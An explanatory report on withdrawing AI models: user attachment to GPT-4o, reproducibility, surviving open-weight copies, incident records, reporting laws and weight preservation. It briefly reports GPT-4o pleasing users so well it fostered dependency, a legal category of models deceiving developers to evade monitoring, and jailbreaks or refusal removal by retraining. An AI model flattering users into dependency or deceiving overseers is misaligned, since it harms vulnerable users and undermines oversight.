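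At the time of the first removal, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that ChatGPT should be more careful about advice on personal decisions, but that losing this help without warning could be a blow to someone who already relies on it. For a person in crisis, an abrupt change might itself be a safety risk. Developers who dismiss all attachment as irrational may also miss useful reports, because regular users can notice changes that general tests don't detect.

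However, users' attachment may be a symptom of a fault in the model. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign to keep the model was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. A campaign alone is weak evidence of harm, since people also campaign for things that are good for them, but the argument is stronger when there is separate evidence. Some of what the campaigners missed may also be impossible to restore safely. Fortune reported that they blamed the newer model's coldness partly on guardrails that OpenAI had added to detect health concerns and discourage social relationships with the chatbot.

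Users' attachment to a model should carry little weight in deciding whether to withdraw it if it endangers other people. If the main danger is to the users themselves, their wishes count for more, but the people at greatest risk may be the least able to judge it. In both cases, the users' loss should influence how the developer withdraws the model. The developer could first close the model to new users, let existing users save their conversations, explain the reason plainly and direct people in distress to human help. If the risk allows a delay, the people who depend on the model most should get it. In 2026 OpenAI let organisations keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after individual users had lost it.

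### Research that nobody can repeat

Withdrawing a model also prevents other scientists from rerunning the experiments that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026 for the 50 language models that appeared most often. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model was due to be retired within two years of the paper's publication or had already been retired, including 2.9% in which it had already been retired. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an extreme case, with 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it appearing after Anthropic had retired it.

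The 41.6% figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected retirement dates, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none, so their roughly 1,400 mentions were counted as safe. OpenAI has since announced that it will remove both models from its API on 14 January 2027. Any paper that mentions either model and was published after mid-January 2025 now falls within the two-year limit, which could raise the share to as much as 58%.

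Retirement doesn't make a finding wrong, and another host may still offer the model. An experiment may also not be repeatable even while the model is in service, because of the unannounced changes described earlier. The study also relied on abstracts, which often leave out the exact version. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that journals require the full version name and the date of use. They prefer models with public weights for work that others must be able to repeat years later, because researchers can store the weights alongside the paper.

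Researchers' need for access is more urgent after a safety withdrawal, because they may need the faulty model to find out what went wrong or to check medical results that relied on it. After the public service ends, the developer could let approved researchers use the model on isolated computers, which would preserve the evidence without returning the model to any product.

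## Withdrawing a model whose weights are public

A researcher who has stored a model's weights can repeat an experiment even after the developer withdraws the model. Anyone with a copy can keep running it, including people who use it to cause harm. The developer can make the public weights harder to find and warn users, but it cannot turn off copies on other people's computers.

### How the copies multiply

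Many copies are private, on laptops and company servers, and nobody has a list of them. Others are on public sites in several forms. A mirror is an unchanged copy under another account. A compressed version stores each weight less precisely so the model can run on cheaper hardware. A fine-tuned descendant has been trained further, and a merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.

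*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged. A model that shares only another model's architecture or code does not count. This definition also suits withdrawals, because a fault learned in training is in the weights.

A model's descendants can matter more than the original. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) maps how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. Half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. Yet fewer than 30% of models on the site named their parent. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that the field for naming a parent is optional and that nobody verifies it.

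Compressed copies are especially common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 models whose safety training had been removed, or about 2.4 per model. It also found that such copies stay available after the original disappears.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, trained it on a filtered part of LAION-5B, an index of billions of online images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the index included known images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* (2024), the Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about a third. Neither figure shows how many of the images were in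 the part used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5.

LAION, the non-profit that published the index, took it down at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The model stayed up for those eight months. Runway, the company that had published it on Hugging Face, removed it on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code it had not been maintaining. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted such models withdrawn because they could still produce abuse images.

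Comfy-Org, which makes software for running image models, created an archive page with a replacement copy the same day, on the evening of 29 August. A data set on Hugging Face records 673,077 downloads of it by 20 August 2025. A community mirror was downloaded far more often. Its counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Both counter figures cover only about the previous 30 days. They also overstate the number of users, because an automated system may download the file every time it starts.

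Other versions never depended on Runway's page. Apple published *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a conversion for its own devices, more than a year before the removal, and it was still online a year after. OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, a compressed version for Intel's software, was also still online then. New versions also kept appearing. One later conversion on Hugging Face used the community mirror as its source, and ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* was a copy of Comfy-Org's copy.

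Horwitz and colleagues counted 3,038 references to Runway's deleted page. If each came from a different descendant, and those descendants listed their parent no more often than other models on the site did, the family had more than 10,000 members. This estimate is rough, but the declared links are clearly incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page lists version 1.4 as the parent of its copy, but according to the model card reproduced by flishh in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, training started from version 1.2. A search for models that list Runway's page would miss Comfy-Org's copy.

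The card on flishh's mirror also describes the original as "deprecated" without giving a reason. It warns that the training data contains adult material but does not mention the abuse images, so people who rely on the card could conclude that the model is merely old.

### Gemma

Google's Gemma models have public weights, and Google also offered them in AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her, with links to fake news articles. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. In a 1 November post, quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there and wrote, "We never intended this". Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to Android Authority's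 *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

In the terms used here, this was a restriction aimed at a particular group of users. Google could reasonably expect fewer casual users to mistake Gemma's answers for facts. The restriction did not change the model, and Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. In her letter, summarised in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she puts Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million and tells Google to shut its models down until it can control them. Google could have closed the API, but it could not have shut down the copies already downloaded, even if ordered to.

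Blackburn also argued that Google knew how to prevent the fault, because its Gemini model did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. One question is weak evidence for that. Gemini is a hosted product, and if a filter or web search produced its better answer, Google could not have added either to copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded.

Gemma returned to AI Studio with its next generation. In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google offered two of the new models there and linked to the weights on Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Gemma family had more than 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants by April 2026.

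### What a developer can still do

| Step | What it achieves | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the model from its repository | Ends downloads from the best-known address and breaks programs that fetch it from there | Mirrors and existing copies |
| End hosted access | Stops people who cannot run the model themselves | Other hosts and private servers |
| Publish an advisory with file fingerprints | Explains the fault and identifies exact copies | Converted, compressed and retrained versions |
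| Change the licence | Sets terms for people who obtain the model later | Rights that users already have |
| Ask hosts to delist descendants | Makes the family harder to find | Descendants that nobody has identified |
| Release a safer replacement | Gives willing users an alternative | Users who prefer the old model |

Removal is worth doing even though copies survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It will do much less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. Even deleting every copy of the original might not be enough. Horwitz and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes reconstruct a deleted model's weights from its descendants.

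Announcing a removal in advance can give users time to copy the model elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it took the models down. Users organised an archiving effort, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Deployers of a hosted model need notice so that they can switch, but those who have downloaded the weights can keep using them after the public page closes. If a fault is severe, the developer should therefore arrange privately for the main hosts to remove the model on the same day, and publish the advisory then.

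Hosted access to an open model ends in much the same way as hosted access to any other model. DeepInfra, a hosting company, dropped Stable Diffusion 1.5 because few people used it there. According to its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, the company redirects requests to another model. A developer that wants to end hosted access has to ask each host to stop serving the model, and some may refuse.

#### Fingerprints and descendants

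A file's fingerprint is a hash, which changes if even one byte of the file changes. One of the two files in Comfy-Org's archive has the same hash as Runway's original, so a host could find and block it automatically. The other holds the same model at lower precision with an extra header, so its hash is different. An advisory should include the hashes of common conversions as well as the original.

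Finding the remaining descendants means comparing model weights. *modelDNA* describes a method that reads 100–300 MB from a typical seven-billion-parameter model and can estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests a way to tell which of two related models came first. In three families whose models had all been compressed, the method correctly ordered all 37 parent-child pairs when it could use all the related models for comparison. It needs weights in a common format and cannot identify which models went into a merge.

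Even an accurate tool for finding models derived from a withdrawn one would make many mistakes across a whole site. Suppose 10,000 of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories descend from the withdrawn model. A tool that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 9,900 correct matches and about 2,900 false ones. More than a fifth of the flagged models would be unrelated, so a person should check each match before the host removes anything.

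Whether a descendant should be withdrawn depends on why the original was. If the developer had no right to distribute the weights, a descendant probably has the same problem. If the original was withdrawn for faulty behaviour, further training may have fixed the fault or made it worse, so the host should test the descendant or ask its owner to. Merged models need the same test, since a small share of the faulty weights may reproduce the fault.

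#### Licences and replacements

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence grants irrevocable rights, though it also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Nobody is likely to check whether a hobbyist has done so. A new licence works best on companies that want to stay within the law, and those companies would probably respond to a clear advisory anyway. Google changed the licence for Gemma 4, but to a more permissive one.

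A replacement helps only if users choose to switch to it. Comfy-Org's page described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations behind, yet people and programs were still downloading its community mirror millions of times a month. Some may have needed the old model for add-ons or tests that newer models did not support. A replacement should therefore be safer and also work with the same software and hardware as the old model.

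*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) points out that software can also keep a reference to a model long after it has stopped using the model. The paper suggests that hosting sites publish retirement dates and licence changes in a form that software can read, as OpenAI already does with its shutdown dates.

### Withdrawn datasets and retracted papers

Nobody has measured how many deployers stop using an open model after its developer withdraws it. The closest evidence is about withdrawn datasets. One study found 21 GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, after its withdrawal. A later paper, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found only four in December 2022. Use may have fallen, but the two counts may not be comparable, because the later search relied on Google after a search of GitHub itself had found none. Neither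 count could include private projects.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that withdrawn datasets continue to appear in peer-reviewed papers. Poor explanations may be part of the problem. The paper cites a review of six prominent dataset withdrawals, and the creators gave no reason for three of them. It recommends that the original page stay online with a report on why the data was removed.

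A clear notice does not necessarily stop people from using the material. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 retracted scientific papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. OpenAlex marked 392 as retracted, but 53% of the 397 had citations from a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been criticisms, and the researchers tried to check this but failed. The study also estimated that a large collection of papers used for AI training contained about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

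Datasets resemble models in that copies easily become separated from the notices about them. They are a weaker guide to how quickly use of a withdrawn model declines. A dataset does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, and a citation may be only a passing mention, whereas a downloaded model can produce harmful output immediately. Models also become outdated quickly, so many users will eventually stop using a faulty one for reasons unrelated to the withdrawal.

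### Stronger tests before release

Because developers cannot undo the release of weights, there is a good case for requiring stronger evidence before it. Suppose a model with a hidden fault harms 100 people a month. If it is hosted and the developer finds the fault and turns the model off after one month, the total is 100. If the weights are public and use halves every year, the total is:

100 × 12 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1,730

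A one-year halving time is plausible for a popular model. Downloads of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 mirror fell slightly faster than that between April and November 2025, though two readings are weak evidence of a trend. The failure rate would have to be about 17 times lower to keep the total harm the same as for the hosted model. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 52,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

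When a model's weights are public, more tests of whether it refuses dangerous requests are not enough, because users can retrain it. A model that refuses every such request on the day of its release may answer them a week later. The developer also has to test what the model can do once somebody removes its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues go further and recommend that developers of the most advanced models keep control of access to them.

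The main reply is that this control has drawbacks for deployers. Fable 5's users lost access for 18 days over a dispute they had no part in, and Kim found that most open-source projects moved off a hosted model only after it had shut down. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model avoids both problems. It also avoids unannounced changes, because it can keep the exact version it tested.

The hospital has that independence only if it stores the weights and has computers that can run them. If it uses an open model through a host, the host can drop the model at short notice, though the hospital may find another host. A hospital that runs its own copy also has to watch for advisories, because the copy will keep running even if someone finds a serious fault in it.

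The two arguments are strongest for different models. For a small model that translates or summarises, the worst likely fault is moderate, and deployers gain a lot from being able to keep it. For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, even a small chance of a missed danger may outweigh deployers' convenience. An unsure developer could offer the model as a hosted service for six months while outside testers try to break it, and publish the weights only if they find no severe danger. That delay would matter to users, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The delay would reduce risk very little if another company had already published an equally capable model.

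## Recording the withdrawal and deciding whether the model returns

After a withdrawal, the developer has to explain what went wrong and decide whether the model can return, and it needs a good incident record for both. The developer has to collect most of that record in the days around the withdrawal, because logs expire and engineers soon change the system that failed.

### What the incident record should contain

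Suppose a model called Larch 2 translates pharmacies' instructions for patients. A new snapshot sometimes leaves the English word "once" untranslated. In Spanish, "once" means eleven, so a patient who should take one tablet a day could read the dose as eleven. A short record might look like this, with all times Pacific.

| What to record | Entry for Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| Snapshot and settings | larch-2-2026-10-05, live from 5 October, with system prompt 14, medicine glossary 3 and temperature 0.2, on the developer's own service and one partner host |
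| First sign of trouble | 9 October, 16:20: a pharmacist reports a wrong label, and support files it as a typing error. 12 October, 08:40: a second pharmacist reports the same fault, and support alerts the person on call |
| Evidence | The snapshot leaves "once" untranslated in 12 of 400 test instructions, and the previous snapshot in none. An engineer saves the weights, settings, requests and replies at 09:50 |
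| Decisions | 12 October, 10:05: the person on call turns off medicine translation into Spanish. 13:30: the committee orders a rollback, over the product manager's objection that a new glossary would be enough |
| People affected | A search of the logs finds 261 wrong labels among 9,200 containing the word. Pharmacies trace the patients for 243 of them, and two people needed treatment. One day of the partner's logs is missing |
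| Notices sent | Partner host at 10:15, and 31 deployers by 15:20. Two do not reply, and staff phone them the next morning |
| Proof of removal | 13 October, 14:12: last reply from the snapshot. 16:00: test requests fail under all four of its names on both hosts. The alarm stays on until 13 November |
| Still unknown | Why this snapshot has the fault, and how many wrong labels the missing logs contained |

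A developer might be tempted to leave out the entry for 9 October. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the week, pharmacies received nearly 100 of the 261 after the first report. A record that began on 12 October would make the response look fast and hide the need to train the support staff.

Each entry should state when an event happened and, if different, when the developer learned of it, because reporting deadlines usually start when the developer learns of the event. Staff should add entries as events occur and correct them with dated notes, leaving the original wording in place.

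Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, set out what a reviewer would need to check an AI-assisted decision after the model is gone. Their list includes the model version, sampling settings, instructions, tools and policies in force at the time, and the raw replies as well as any summary. They do not count a check as independent if the checker and the decision-makers report to the same management. A developer could send a hash of the record to an outside auditor on the day of the withdrawal. The auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the record, without having seen its contents at the time.

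The record should preserve a model's explanation of its own behaviour as output, but not treat it as evidence of what caused that behaviour. In one test, two Llama models each decided 50 cases three times. In 38 of the 100 model-case pairs, the decision stayed the same but the wording of the reason changed. Different wording can express the same reason, but the explanations were less stable than the decisions.

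The public version should leave out some details, such as patients' names or a jailbreak that still works elsewhere. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule would suit incident records. If other companies' models are likely to share a severe fault, O'Brien and colleagues expect outsiders to be closely involved in the follow-up, so those companies may need the full version too.

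### The card of a withdrawn model

The model card should stay public at its old address, because contracts, research papers and copies of the model will continue to refer to it. A notice at the top should name the withdrawn snapshot, give the date and reason, and tell readers what to do. For Larch 2 it could read:

> Version larch-2-2026-10-05 was withdrawn on 13 October 2026. It could leave the English word "once" untranslated in Spanish medicine labels, and "once" means "eleven" in Spanish. All Spanish medicine labels produced from 5 to 12 October need to be checked. Earlier versions do not have this fault.

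The notice should link to the incident record. Below the notice, the card should list every snapshot with its status and keep "withdrawn" separate from "retired". A deployer may need to recheck everything a withdrawn model produced, but may safely leave a retired model's old results unchecked. If the card was wrong, the developer should show the old and new text together, with the date, the reason and the results affected.

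Proposals for marking withdrawn datasets offer some guidance, and differ mainly in who would use the mark. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* proposes an explanatory page, which helps people who visit it but not a program that downloads the file automatically. Software could read the status field in Evaluation Cards, but its labels don't distinguish dangerous datasets from those that are merely old. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* proposes machine-readable retirement dates, which could warn projects before a download stops working, but a date alone doesn't explain the danger either.

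A model card could include an explanation for people and a machine-readable status of "withdrawn for cause" that links to it. If the model has public weights, the developer should also put the notice in the weights' configuration file on any official page that stays up. Copies made after that would carry the warning unless somebody removed it.

### What developers must report to governments

California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which both states define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 is already in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that set out the Act's current text, uses California's definition of an incident almost word for word. It covers four situations:

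- Someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
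- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for high-risk systems.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | Since January 2026 |
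| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
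| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the incident | Probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |

In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives the range of deadlines under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and the article's original start date of August 2026. As the amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, the July 2026 amendment did not directly postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is hard to see who Article 73 could apply to. The amendment did not delay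 the duties for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

New York's reporting deadline may pass before anyone understands the cause of an incident. Under Section 1422 of the Act, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Waiting for a formal finding does not extend the deadline. Both states allow the developer to amend its report, so it can file what it knows and add the cause later.

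The reports to California and New York are too brief to replace an incident record. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. They don't specifically ask which snapshot failed, how many people it affected or whether it is still running. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the annual summaries that California will publish from 2027 and New York from 2028 will be anonymised, so deployers will have to rely on what developers publish themselves.

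California's and New York's reporting duties cover all frontier developers, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine them $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois will have similar requirements from the start of 2027.

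#### Must a developer report the withdrawal itself?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a report just because a developer has withdrawn a model. Both require one after a critical incident, even if the model stays in service. The Larch 2 fault would probably not qualify, although two people needed treatment, because a mistranslation is not a loss of control in the usual sense. The GPT-4o rollback would not have qualified either, and nothing published about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests that the jailbreak did. New York's office may consider asking for more information after critical incidents, but that would not cover a withdrawal without one.

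EU law requires more. A report under Article 55 must cover possible corrective measures as well as the serious incident, so it should include any withdrawal made in response. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 20 will require providers to inform deployers when they withdraw a system because it breaks the Act. If the system poses a risk, the provider will also have to tell the authorities what it has done. But if there has been no serious incident, a developer that withdraws a general-purpose model because its tests are out of date would not have to report the withdrawal under either article.

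When a model is withdrawn because of a fault, deployers may need to recheck months of work, whether or not a regulator considers the fault serious. To protect deployers, their contracts should require the developer to notify them of every withdrawal for cause and give the reason.

### Conditions for return

When a developer suspends a model, it should publish the conditions for its return and a date by which it will either restore the model or retire it. Otherwise, deployers can't tell whether to wait or to move permanently. These conditions would suit Larch 2:

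| Condition | Check | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers understand the cause | Training without a suspect batch of labels removes the fault, and adding the batch to the older snapshot's training produces it | A plausible explanation that nobody has tested |
| The original failure no longer occurs | 30,000 new instructions containing "once" produce no failures | The 400 instructions that exposed the fault |
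| No new fault has appeared | The repaired snapshot does as well as the last trusted one in every language and direction | A higher average score |
| The evaluations cover the exact version | Testers repeat all release tests with the live prompt, glossary and filters, on both hosts | Results from an engineer's copy |
| Traffic returns in stages | Pharmacists check each label before printing it, first at 1% of traffic and then at 10% | Waiting for complaints |

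If there are no failures in 30,000 instructions, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 10,000, which is the limit the developer has chosen here.

If engineers never find the cause, the model may return only with a restriction that prevents the harm whatever the cause is. Larch 2, for instance, could go back to translating hotel menus with medicine translation turned off. If the problem was misuse, understanding the cause also means finding out who was responsible and how they gained access. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, this takes several months, and the company lifts its limit on prompts only after identifying the attackers and adding tracking.

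Checking for new faults also produces false alarms. Suppose the developer compares the two snapshots on 40 independent test sets and flags any decline that chance would produce one time in 20. Even if the repair did no damage, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. The developer should repeat each flagged test with fresh questions. On average, 40 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1 false flags would remain after the second round. Deciding on this procedure in advance makes it harder for a hurried team to dismiss a real decline as chance.

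The repaired model should come back under a new snapshot name so that the old name can keep returning an error. Deployers should choose when to switch back, since many will have tested and adopted a fallback by then.

California and New York also require a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. Retraining the weights would probably count, but a company could argue that adding a new filter does not.

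#### Passing the failure test and still being unfit

Suppose engineers repair Larch 2 by training it on thousands of correct translations of "once". It then makes no mistakes in 30,000 English instructions. But pharmacies also use the model to translate from Spanish, where "once gotas" means "eleven drops". The training has taught the model to read "once" as a single time in either language, and it now translates 2% of the instructions that say "once gotas" as "one drop". Patients would receive an eleventh of the correct dose. Testing any number of English instructions would not reveal this error.

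A cruder repair would filter out every label containing the word. The model would then make no errors on the failure test, because a blocked label can't be wrong, but pharmacies would lose much of the service. Testers should therefore count useful answers as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 had a milder version of this problem.

Staged traffic helps catch a repair that worked in testing but not in the pharmacies' own software. About 1,300 labels a day contain the word, so pharmacists would check 13 of them at the 1% stage. If the old 3% failure rate had returned, they would have only a 33% chance of seeing a faulty label that day (1 − 0.97^13). At the 10% stage they would check 130 labels and have a 98% chance. Because pharmacists check each label before a patient receives it, the developer can move to the second stage quickly. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would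 almost certainly go unnoticed at either stage, so the larger test has to come first.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

If the model does not return, the developer must decide what to do with its weights. An investigator may need them long after the service ends, and commercial models do not stay in service for long. Ku and Siddiqui rechecked Siddiqui's earlier census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The census is only a sample, and its release dates may not be the dates when each host first offered the model.

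The EU's record-keeping rules cover much longer periods. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specified documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to keep the model available, and both are among the rules postponed until December 2027 or later. If a provider launched a high-risk system on the day its model was released, and the model was retired after the median time, the provider would have to keep the documents for more than eight and a half years afterwards.

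Good records still let an investigator establish what the model decided and what information it had, but not what it would have decided in different circumstances. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan in 2028 and the applicant asks in 2031 whether a different name would have changed the result. Unless the bank ran that comparison at the time, somebody has to run the old model again.

Testing the replacement instead of the withdrawn model could give the wrong answer. Groq, a hosting company, recommended that users of Llama 3.3 70B move to GPT-OSS 120B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models' saved decisions to approve or decline 50 cases. The models disagreed on 19 cases (38%, 95% interval 26% to 52%). The old model approved 23 cases and the replacement approved six.

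The models' settings differed, and the researchers made this comparison after the data existed, so the 38% is only a rough guide. But random variation probably doesn't explain most of it. When Siddiqui gave each model the same case three times, the decision varied in only 2 of 100 combinations of model and case in each model family. Llama's weights are public, so an investigator could still run it on another host. A closed model can be run again only if the developer has kept the weights.

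The main argument for deleting a withdrawn model's weights is that they could be stolen. If a model was withdrawn because it could help attack a power grid, a stolen copy would be beyond anyone's control. Deletion also removes the temptation to bring a dangerous model back when business is poor. A developer that had no right to use the training data may also have no right to keep the weights.

Deleting a model protects against theft less than it seems to, because the developer usually still has the data and code needed to train a similar one. The developer also has to maintain strong security anyway, because its newer models may be at least as dangerous. Deletion destroys evidence that could show whether the developer was at fault, which gives a company facing lawsuits a bad reason to favour it. Storage is rarely a serious obstacle to keeping a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored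 at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

Keeping the weights is therefore the better default, and Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights for the long term is a good precedent. But weights alone don't recreate a service that also had prompts, filters and routing rules. The developer should store the whole configuration offline and encrypted, require two people from different teams to open it, and check once a year that it still reproduces a known reply. It should also agree on terms for outside investigators to run tests, since evidence that only the developer can examine will not settle a dispute about the developer's conduct.

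Before deleting a model because the law requires it, or because the model is very dangerous and cannot be protected, the developer should, as far as the law allows, finish the investigation and run the comparisons that a court or regulator is likely to ask for. Ku and Siddiqui recommend writing down the test rules before seeing the results, and listing the questions that nobody tested. The developer also has to decide how many times to repeat each request, because nobody can run more tests after deletion. In Ku and Siddiqui's example, if 30 repeats of a request produce no change in the decision, the change rate could still be about 11%, and it takes 157 such repeats to bring that figure below 2.4%.
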